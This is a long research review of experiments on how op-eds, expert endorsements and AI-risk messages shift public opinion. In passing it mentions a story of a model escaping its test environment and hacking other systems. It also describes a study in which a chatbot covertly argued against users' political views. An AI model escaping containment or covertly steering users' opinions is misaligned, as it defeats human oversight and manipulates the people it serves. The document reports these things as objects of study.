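No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of telling people how many AI experts agree about the technology's dangers. The closest public equivalent is the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which the Center for AI Safety published partly to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take the most severe risks seriously. Readers can see from the list of signatories that Geoffrey Hinton signed, but they can't tell what share of the field would have.

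A message stating what share of AI experts are worried about catastrophe would be less impressive than the equivalent message on climate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes from AI a chance of more than 10%. That figure would be alarming for any technology, but it also means that most respondents put the chance lower, and nobody knows which of these two facts people would remember.

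Surveys about priorities show even less agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% choosing them, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the experts had picked at random. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that existential threat was not their main worry.

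These surveys mean that "experts agree AI could end humanity" would be a misleading message, and that the climate results apply only to narrower claims on which AI researchers agree. The surveys don't show that experts think AI is safe, because someone who worries most about cyberattacks may also consider extinction a serious possibility.

### When experts take sides

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how this affected the journal's credibility, in an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the original, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang compared the two groups separately among Trump supporters and Biden supporters. The effects below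 are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Biden would have handled COVID-19 better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

All four losses of trust among Trump supporters were statistically significant. Among Biden supporters, only the small gain in the first row was significant. *Nature*'s endorsement did almost nothing to change minds about the candidates.

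Reading about the endorsement affected what Trump supporters chose to read, as well as their survey answers. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Of the Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37% asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14 points lower among those who had. The loss of trust was also two to three times larger among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely than among those who were sure there had been one, which suggests that it came from learning about the endorsement rather than from priming.

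Near the end of the study, all participants read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, giving the 97% figure on climate change. Trump supporters who had just learned of the endorsement were only 0.05 SD less inclined to believe that at least 90% of climate scientists agree than those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the quotation worked about as well as the average consensus message, which raises that belief by 0.55 SD, then it persuaded Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement nearly as much as those who didn't. So a large drop in trust need not mean an equally large drop in persuasion. Distrust may instead have its effect earlier, when people decide what to read.

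Most op-eds by experts argue for a policy rather than a candidate, which seems safer for their credibility. Zhang contrasts the *Nature* result with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in which climate scientists who advocated policies lost little or no credibility. The experiments also differ in who was advocating, since Kotcher and colleagues tested individual scientists and Zhang tested a famous journal. Zhang also asked participants only once, so the distrust may have faded within weeks. No group read *Nature*'s criticism of Trump without the endorsement, which would be the closest match to an AI scientist attacking a government's record.

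### Warnings about AI from different people

Few experiments attribute the same AI warning to several kinds of messenger. Brodeur and colleagues' test covers only energy use and compares only scientists with the news. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment with the widest range of messengers, from April 2026. Each of 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds with a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI. The public record includes the design and raw data but no results. With about 106 people per messenger, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 SD or more, far larger than the source effects that Gallegos and colleagues or Brodeur and colleagues found.

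Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters statements on AI by five prominent people, with the names removed. Of these voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as a threat to working people, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's praise of AI. The study did not test whether knowing the speaker changes agreement, which would have required a second group that saw the same statements with the names attached.

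*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) separates credibility into competence (being able to give correct information) and trustworthiness (being willing to). Company heads know the technology but have money at stake. A chief executive who warns about their own product speaks against their apparent interest, which might earn trust or look like advertising.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups in which warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, which was much more persuasive. But they also changed other parts of the script, and participants were not randomly assigned to the versions. The result therefore can't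 establish that the incident was more persuasive than the names, though it is a good reason to run an experiment comparing real incidents with famous names.

Polls on whom people trust don't fill the gap. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Americans' trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, while one adult in five trusted nobody. But Brodeur and colleagues' participants were no more persuaded by a professor's op-ed than by the same op-ed from a journalist, and the same may be true of people who say they trust professors.

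For now, we can only guess from experiments on other subjects, but adding "professor of computer science" to a well-argued article on AI probably moves its readers by a point or two on a 100-point scale, if at all. The credential may matter more when an editor decides whether to print the article or a reader decides whether to open it, which experiments that show everyone the text can't measure. A messenger whom half the audience associates with the opposing party could be much less persuasive than an unknown professor, but nobody has yet tested that with a warning about AI.

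## From effects on readers to effects on public opinion

An op-ed can move its readers by half an SD and still leave national opinion almost exactly where it was, because hardly anyone reads it. If opinions don't spread from readers to other people, the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

$$\text{change in national opinion} = \text{share of adults who read the piece} \times \text{average change among those readers}$$

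The 2018 op-ed experiment estimated the second term, at least for people who read the piece because a survey showed it to them. It couldn't estimate the first term because the researchers decided who read what.

### The price of changing a mind

Coppock and colleagues filled the gap with a rough estimate of readership. They used it to work out what an op-ed costs for each mind it changes, much as campaigns work out the cost of an extra vote:

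$$\text{cost per mind changed} = \frac{\text{cost of the op-ed}}{\text{readers} \times \text{share of readers whose minds change}}$$

| Input | Optimistic case | Cautious case | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5,000 | $50,000 | The low end of what ghost-writers charge to write and place an op-ed, from informal inquiries; the rough price of an advertisement of the same size in the *New York Times* opinion section |
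| Readers | 400,000 | 200,000 | Circulation figures combined with guesses; half of that |
| Share whose minds change | 20% | 10% | The experiment's rise in agreement; half of that |
| Cost per mind changed | $5,000 / 80,000 = about 6 cents | $50,000 / 20,000 = $2.50 | |

The number of readers is the weakest input. For the *New York Times*, the researchers multiplied a circulation of 2,134,150 by the 95% of readers who look at the opinion section, then by the 25% of those who read any particular op-ed, which gives 506,861. The circulation is an industry figure from 2014, and the 95% comes from the newspaper's own survey. The 25% is a generous guess, because the researchers "imagine that at most" one reader in four reads a given piece and use this maximum as their estimate. For *USA Today* and *Newsweek*, they also guessed the share who read the opinion section. If only one reader in twenty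 reads a given op-ed, both costs rise fivefold, to about 31 cents and $12.50.

The 20% figure has a better basis, but it describes readers immediately after they finish the article. Half of the effect (0.26 SD) remained a month later. Under the bell-curve assumption, that raises agreement by only 10 points, so the cautious case is also a fair estimate of the share of readers whose minds stay changed for a month.

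Coppock and colleagues consider 50 cents to $3 a reasonable range for the cost of changing one person's mind with an op-ed. That is cheap, but it excludes the cost of writing articles that no editor accepts. An unpaid academic who places one op-ed in five has to write five articles for each one published.

### What this does to a whole country

The same researchers estimated that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of US adults. They calculated that if a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion shifts by 0.02 percentage points (0.2% × 10%).

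In a country of roughly 250 million adults, that is 500,000 readers and 50,000 changed minds, or one adult in 5,000. To detect a shift of 0.02 percentage points reliably, a pollster would have to interview nearly 100 million people before the op-ed appeared and as many again afterwards. So if polls don't change after a famous article, that is no evidence that it failed to persuade its readers.

Even under more generous assumptions, the effect on national opinion is small. The four outlets that published the op-eds in the experiment had a combined circulation of about 9 million. If all of those people had read the same op-ed and a fifth had changed their minds, national opinion would have moved by 0.7 points. Publishing more op-eds adds to the effect only insofar as they reach new readers. At 0.02 points each, it would take fifty to move national opinion by one point, assuming no overlap between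 their audiences, no fading of the effect and no replies from the other side. In practice, mostly the same people read the opinion page each week, and the page prints opposing views. Coppock and colleagues think this is how op-eds can persuade their readers while overall public opinion stays fairly stable.

### Who chooses to read

People who choose to read an op-ed also differ from people assigned to read it in a survey, which could make the effect per reader larger or smaller. Republicans moved further than Democrats toward the views in the libertarian op-eds, so people who chose to read Rand Paul on the flat tax may have moved more than the average participant. But many of them probably favoured a flat tax already, so the op-ed may have strengthened their support without increasing the number of supporters.

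The number of readers seems to be the bigger problem. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that people avoid news from outlets they don't know, but that when they do see it, it changes their opinions about as much as news from established outlets. An article on AI in an obscure newsletter may therefore persuade each reader about as well as one in a national newspaper, but change public opinion much less because so few people open it.

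Even removing the price barely increases readership. In an experiment with 5,059 Pennsylvania residents, Hopkins and Gorton (2024) offered 2,529 of them a free online subscription to a leading newspaper in their state, as described in *Unsubscribed and undemanding*. Only 44 accepted, according to CJR's *They gave local news away for free. Virtually nobody wanted it* (2024). Andrew Trexler made a similar offer to about 500 North Carolina voters, and 3.8% accepted, according to PsyPost's *Free newspaper subscriptions were offered to thousands. The results were stunningly bleak*. The newspaper also emailed those participants dozens of newsletters. They opened more than half of them, but Trexler still found none of the civic benefits he was looking for.

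### When people can ignore the newspaper

Delivering a printed newspaper avoids the problem of uptake, since nobody has to click anything. In *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) tested this in Prince William County, Virginia, before the 2005 election for governor. They found 3,347 households that took neither of Washington's two main newspapers. They randomly assigned 965 to receive the *Washington Post* for about ten weeks, 950 to receive the *Washington Times*, and the other 1,432 to receive neither. In the week after the election, they interviewed 1,081 people again.

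The lack of a clear effect on people's opinions is only weak evidence that the papers didn't change them, because the sample was small. On an index of broad political views, people who had received either paper were less than a tenth of an SD more liberal than the control group, but the true effect could be anything from zero to about 0.2 SD.

Votes appeared to move much more. The share of people who said they had voted for the Democrat was 6.6 points higher among those who had received either paper. Gerber and colleagues suggest that both papers carried so much bad news for Republicans that autumn that their slants mattered little. But the free papers raised the share of people who read a newspaper several times a week by only 7 points, so if both figures are right, nearly every new regular reader would have had to become a Democratic voter. The question about reading probably missed some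 people who looked at their free copies. The vote estimate may also be too high, since its standard error is 2.9 points.

A better test of the gap between surveys and ordinary life uses the same articles in both. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, started with 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, none of whom subscribed to the local newspaper. They offered half of them $30 to come to a laboratory, where a randomly chosen group read four stories from the newspaper's last two Sunday issues. The stories were mostly about Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut the state budget, and were unflattering to him. In the other half, a randomly chosen group received the Sunday paper at home for a month, and the researchers mailed everyone in that half a questionnaire. In total, 417 people came to the laboratory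 and 1,135 returned the questionnaire.

| Share of people who … | Laboratory, no stories | Laboratory, four stories | Home, no newspaper | Home, free newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve of Governor Scott | 32% | 23% | 26% | 27% |
| name the state budget as the most important issue | 23% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| want state workers to pay toward their retirement | 48% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| want cuts in property and business taxes | 38% | 25% | 30% | 27% |

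Six of the 17 outcomes moved significantly in the laboratory and not at home, while one moved at home and not in the laboratory. On average the laboratory effects were about 3 points larger. (That overstates the gap somewhat, because the average ignores the direction of each effect, and luck produces larger differences in a smaller group.)

There was no gap on questions that none of the four stories addressed, and each story that did address a question widened the gap by almost 2 points. This makes the op-ed results harder to apply to ordinary life, because Coppock and colleagues deliberately chose questions close to each op-ed's argument.

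Delay may explain part of the gap. People in the laboratory answered within minutes of reading, while people at home might answer weeks after the first newspaper arrived. Among the 448 people who returned their questionnaires soonest, three of the four largest differences between home and laboratory were no longer statistically significant. People chose when to reply, so this evidence is only suggestive.

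Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, had already found a similar pattern on Medicare and immigration. Information in survey experiments changed people's attitudes, but two real government announcements on the same subjects had no discernible effect except among people exposed to the coverage. Exposure was not random, but the result fits the view that news often fails to persuade because people never see it.

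Sometimes people see the news and learn from it without changing what they want. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to run four experiments with about 15,000 of its readers in total. Participants browsed what looked like the normal site, where the researchers had placed either a true news item or a false version of it. The researchers corrected the false items afterwards. Of those who read that crime had fallen, 68.5% later said it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. Yet the two groups felt equally safe walking at night and were equally willing to allow facial recognition in public places. Results were similar for unemployment, energy and women's pay.

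This result is consistent with the op-ed experiment, because the news items were only a few sentences long, didn't argue for any policy, and were only loosely related to the policy questions. But it suggests that a striking fact about AI may not produce support for a law by itself. Paid advertisements were a reasonable substitute for articles, at least for conveying facts. When the researchers ran the same items in space that advertisers can buy, the one on crime changed readers' knowledge by 24 points instead of 33.

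### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

The most recent comparison between surveys and ordinary use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (November 2026). They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. They instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

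The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 SD, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. These effects come to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a $1,500 monthly payment. The 21-point effect is close to the 20 points for op-eds, and researchers measured both in people they had assigned to an argument.

Part of the tenfold gap is a matter of exposure. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers chose a subject with many openings and added features that steered users toward economic topics. Being in the covert group raised the chance of meeting an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If missed exposure were the only problem, the covert effect should have been about half of the open one:

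$$0.51 \times 0.36 \approx 0.18 \text{ SD}$$

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the covert arguments must also have had much less effect on the people who saw them. They were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. They may also have come weeks before the final survey. Getting people to discuss the subject evidently makes a large difference. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, which moved their opinions by 0.17 SD.

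The covert chatbot's weak effect is little evidence of how well op-eds persuade their readers, so this experiment doesn't justify dividing the op-ed results by ten. Someone who opens an op-ed gets the whole argument at once, under a byline and headline that make its purpose plain, whereas the chatbot could only slip a few sentences into a conversation about something else. Exposure is a problem for both, but it is far worse for articles. Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and 60% of the covert group encountered the subject at least once. People aren't paid to read op-eds, and 99.8% of American adults miss even a successful one.

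### Agendas and decision-makers

Many op-ed writers would reply that they never expected to persuade the average adult. They may want to set the agenda by influencing which subjects people discuss and consider important. They may also be writing for a handful of people who can act. Neither aim depends on moving national opinion, so the figure of 0.02 points doesn't show that either fails.

The best evidence on agendas comes from King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to let them help decide what to publish and when. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject within a broad area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the articles to run in.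 They then compared Twitter posts from across the country in the two weeks. This design can capture effects on people who only heard about the articles from others, which an experiment on individual readers would miss.

About three extra articles produced 13,166 extra posts on the broad policy area over the week. This was a rise of 10.4% relative to the whole week's posts. The researchers report a rise of 62.7% because they compare the week's extra posts with one day's posts. The effect was largest on the first day and had disappeared by the sixth. Much of the increase came from new people posting, with 3,287 more people than usual posting on the first day.

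The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 points toward the position of the articles. That is over a hundred times the national shift estimated for an op-ed, but it measures what people say in public, not what they believe. People who already agreed with the articles may have spoken up. The articles included investigations and interviews as well as opinion pieces, and they mostly ran in quiet weeks, when they had less competition. Even so, this is strong evidence that a few small outlets acting together can get people talking about a subject for several days.

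The evidence is less clear on whether ordinary readers come to think the subject more important. In Tallahassee, reading the four stories in the laboratory raised the share of people who named the state budget as the most important issue by 10 percentage points, but receiving the free newspaper at home had no effect on that share. Changing the whole opinion page for longer may do more. *Home Style Opinion* describes a California newspaper that dropped national politics from its opinion page and filled the space with local writers and subjects. Politically engaged people there felt less distant from the opposing party afterward than similar people in a community whose newspaper had not changed. The study compared only two communities, so some other local difference could explain the result.

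The evidence that op-eds reach decision-makers and change what they do is mostly circumstantial. Coppock and colleagues cite a claim by Sommer and Maycroft that lawmakers routinely circulate op-eds during debates to win over colleagues. They also point to the money organisations spend on op-eds. Scholars at the Cato Institute published 944 op-eds in 2015, 73 of them in the ten largest newspapers, and clients pay ghost-writers up to $25,000 for one. This spending shows that the buyers think op-eds are worth the money, but they may want recognition for the author as much as influence over a law. Researchers have tested messages in experiments on legislators, but nobody appears to have randomised whether an op-ed was published and then followed what happened to a bill.

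## What randomized tests of AI risk messages have found

Nearly all randomized tests of warnings about AI are survey experiments. The main evidence on extinction warnings comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the distraction hypothesis, whose supporters argue that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that technology companies benefit from this.

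### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with a few introductory lines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

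The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-value corrects for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
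| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
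| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI can cause a catastrophe, but the size of the effect is less clear. A shift of 0.25 on a 5-point scale, which has four steps between its ends, should be about 0.56 on a 10-point scale, which has nine, but in June the shift was only 0.31.

The adjustment is necessary because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would be expected to be significant at the 5% level (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or 97%. The simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi's adjusted figures come from a less strict method, but it also requires stronger evidence for each result as the number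 of tests grows.

This matters most for the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, the only sign of distraction in the table. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, but it is hardly different from 0.049. The 95% confidence interval for the June result, calculated from its p-value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely under June's conditions. The two results differ by more than chance usually produces. This might be because half of the participants in May were British, while all of those in June were American, or because people in May rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in June rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of 0.16, with an interval from −0.36 to +0.05, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

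A more basic reason these experiments can't rule out distraction is that participants could rate every harm highly, while the critics mostly worry about scarce things such as news space, research money and legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the harms, which forces a choice, and they also measured petition signing and support for AI policies, but the article's main text reports no results for any of these. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing a year of news coverage.

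The researchers conclude only that they found no consistent evidence that existential warnings systematically distract people from immediate harms. The evidence is now against the claim that such warnings make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. If anything, the February headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause immediate harms too. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, because few people would say that a catastrophe for humanity matters no more than misinformation. Perhaps they used the top of the scale for anything very bad, which is another reason not to read these ratings as priorities.

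### Frightening and hopeful articles

A single sentence about extinction has very little effect on support for developing AI. In an American experiment published in 2021, 55% of people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems.

A full article has a larger effect. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The first focused on the danger, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

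The frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people a little more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risks in the next six months.

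Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well on regulation because it made regulation seem likely to work. The experiment can't establish this, because it randomly assigned only which article people read, not whether they believed in regulation. There was also only one article of each kind, so a better example or a clearer paragraph in one of them could have made the difference. Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

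The style of an AI risk message may have only a small effect on concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim and the other half gave statistics. Both kinds raised concern. The stories about a victim left people more concerned by only 0.06 points, apparently because they were more vivid.

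### Warnings about jobs

The largest single experiment on AI messages concerns jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to support the technology. The balanced statement combined the two.

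| Outcome | Control group | Pessimistic statement | Balanced statement | Optimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on automation and AI | 64% | +6.7 points | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | – | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign a petition on the subject | 45% | no significant change | −3.5 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to act, but didn't make them clearly favour any particular policy. Support for redistribution rose by a similar amount after all three statements, including the optimistic one, which looks like priming. The contrast was clearer on taxing robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

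The article's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", overstates the findings. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, but the pessimistic one had no significant effect. These data give campaigners no reason to fear that warning about job losses will put people off signing. But the warning didn't bring in extra signatures either, and with more than 2,600 people reading it, the researchers would probably have detected an increase of 4 or 5 points.

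Stated willingness to sign also overstates actual signing. More than four in ten people said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% of the sample did so on Change.org. The researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether the pessimistic statement affected how many people signed.

The statements probably had more effect than they would in ordinary life, because participants had to answer every question about their statement correctly before they could continue, and they read no opposing statement. Even so, when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences.

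A warning about one's own job may work differently. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of an AI model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran scenario experiments with internet users in China for *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*. Personal losses, including lost jobs and leaked data, reduced acceptance of generative AI more than harm to society or ethical conflicts did. However, acceptance of a product and opposition to a law are different attitudes, and someone who fears for their job might avoid AI or rush to learn it.

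Pollsters also run randomized tests of job warnings, usually to help candidates. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises experiments that tested more than 1,000 short videos between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that combined AI with economic populism increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The one script included in the report claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, then promises guaranteed jobs, healthcare and housing.

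ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. The experiment is still valid, since random assignment measures the effect of a false claim as well as a true one. But the objection limits what the results can show, because an honest forecast might persuade fewer people. The outcome measure is a larger problem for this report, because a voter may like a candidate who guarantees their healthcare without having changed their mind about AI.

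### From belief to policy to behaviour

Several experiments measured more than one kind of outcome in the same people, so they offer the best evidence of how much messages that change beliefs also change other attitudes. In May 2024, researchers showed Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, covering jobs, healthcare, public safety and education. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a 7-point scale, while the benefit article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also moved people 0.67 points toward thinking the risks outweigh the benefits, but it raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points.

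These figures become easier to compare in SDs, which readers can work out from the reported p-values. The effect on regulation had a p-value of 0.008, which means it was 2.65 times its standard error. With 877 people in the risk group and 1,330 in the control group,

$$\text{SD} \approx \frac{0.21 / 2.65}{\sqrt{1/877 + 1/1330}} \approx 1.8, \qquad \frac{0.21}{1.8} \approx 0.12 \text{ SD}$$

The same method gives a shift of nearly 0.4 SD in views on the balance of risks and benefits, about three times the shift in views on regulation.

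There are two reasons for caution. The write-up gives identical figures for the effects on two different questions (the balance of risks and benefits, and support for developing AI), which may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers were more patient than the control group and may have differed from it in other ways, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

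Brodeur and colleagues found a wider gap in their experiment on AI and energy. The warning about electricity use lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a similar 200-point scale. The effect on support was significant on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-sided test.

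The message about AI saving energy changed beliefs less than the warning did, but it changed policy views more, raising support for government subsidies by 15 points. Brodeur and colleagues offer a convincing explanation: the message was about energy efficiency in buildings, and the subsidy was for AI-run heating and cooling in buildings. The warning was about AI's electricity use in general, which isn't as clearly tied to one law. A message therefore seems more likely to change someone's view of a policy when the policy is an obvious answer to the problem described.

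An experiment on parents supports this. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, told 993 American parents of teenagers that AI improves students' writing while they are using it. About half also read that high school students who had used AI for a semester later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Both groups read about AI and schoolwork, so the difference between them comes from the warning and not from being reminded of the subject.

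The warning made parents' beliefs about AI's effect on thinking skills 0.43 SD more negative and raised the share who would prefer that no student use AI from 44% to 57%. On the bell-curve assumption, this change in preference is about 0.33 SD, three-quarters as large as the change in belief. A ban for students is an obvious response to evidence that AI harms them.

Yet the warning made virtually no difference to how much the same parents would pay for their own child to have AI. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this with real money. Each parent named the most they would pay for a three-month subscription worth $60, and a computer then drew a random sum. If the parent's price was higher than that sum, they received the subscription, and otherwise they received the money. Under these rules, parents do best by answering honestly. They would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI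 than if 20% did.

A warning can persuade parents to support a rule that applies to everyone without changing their private choices, which is a good result for someone who wants a law. Each parent may believe that everyone would be better off without AI and still not want their own child to be the only one without it. In a later experiment, the researchers added a summary of a policy report warning that the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. This lowered the price parents would pay, so stronger evidence can evidently change behaviour too, at least a little.

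Brodeur and colleagues similarly found that the warning about energy reduced people's stated intention to use AI in future, but did not make them significantly more likely to prefer an ordinary thermostat or fridge to an AI-enabled one. These were only stated preferences, so they are weaker evidence than the parents' prices.

### Which danger gets people to act

Few experiments compare messages about several AI harms on the same outcome. The most relevant is a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports its main results. In March 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships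 38 and human extinction 14.

If the researchers set the top score at 100, the index shows how the harms compare but not how many people each message persuaded. The extinction message's score of 14 could mean that it had almost no effect, or that it had a modest effect and the others did somewhat better. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break the signatures down by message.

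The size of the groups also matters. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel (2025), writing as Social Change Lab's director, proposed dividing participants in such experiments among eight groups. With 3,467 people, each group would have about 430. If a quarter of one group signed, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of 8 percentage points or more from another group. That may separate the top of the ranking from the bottom but not order the harms in between.

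The essay attributes the result partly to anger, which it describes as the only emotion that predicted action, and partly to how close the harm seemed in time. It also borrows three explanations from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025): people avoid thinking about death, they find exponential change hard to imagine, and a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue. These are reasonable guesses. The trial randomly varied the harm, though, and not the anger or the sense of closeness. (*From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself relies on a MaxDiff ranking, in which people choose between messages, so it can't show how far any message changes opinion.)

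This trial is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi. Extinction headlines can make people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without making them want to do anything about it, and someone who signs a petition over a noisy data centre may never have thought about superintelligence. A campaign that needs signatures would probably do better with the data centre message. A campaign for rules on the most advanced models would also need to know whether people who sign go on to support such rules, which neither experiment measured.

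### Messages with little or no evidence

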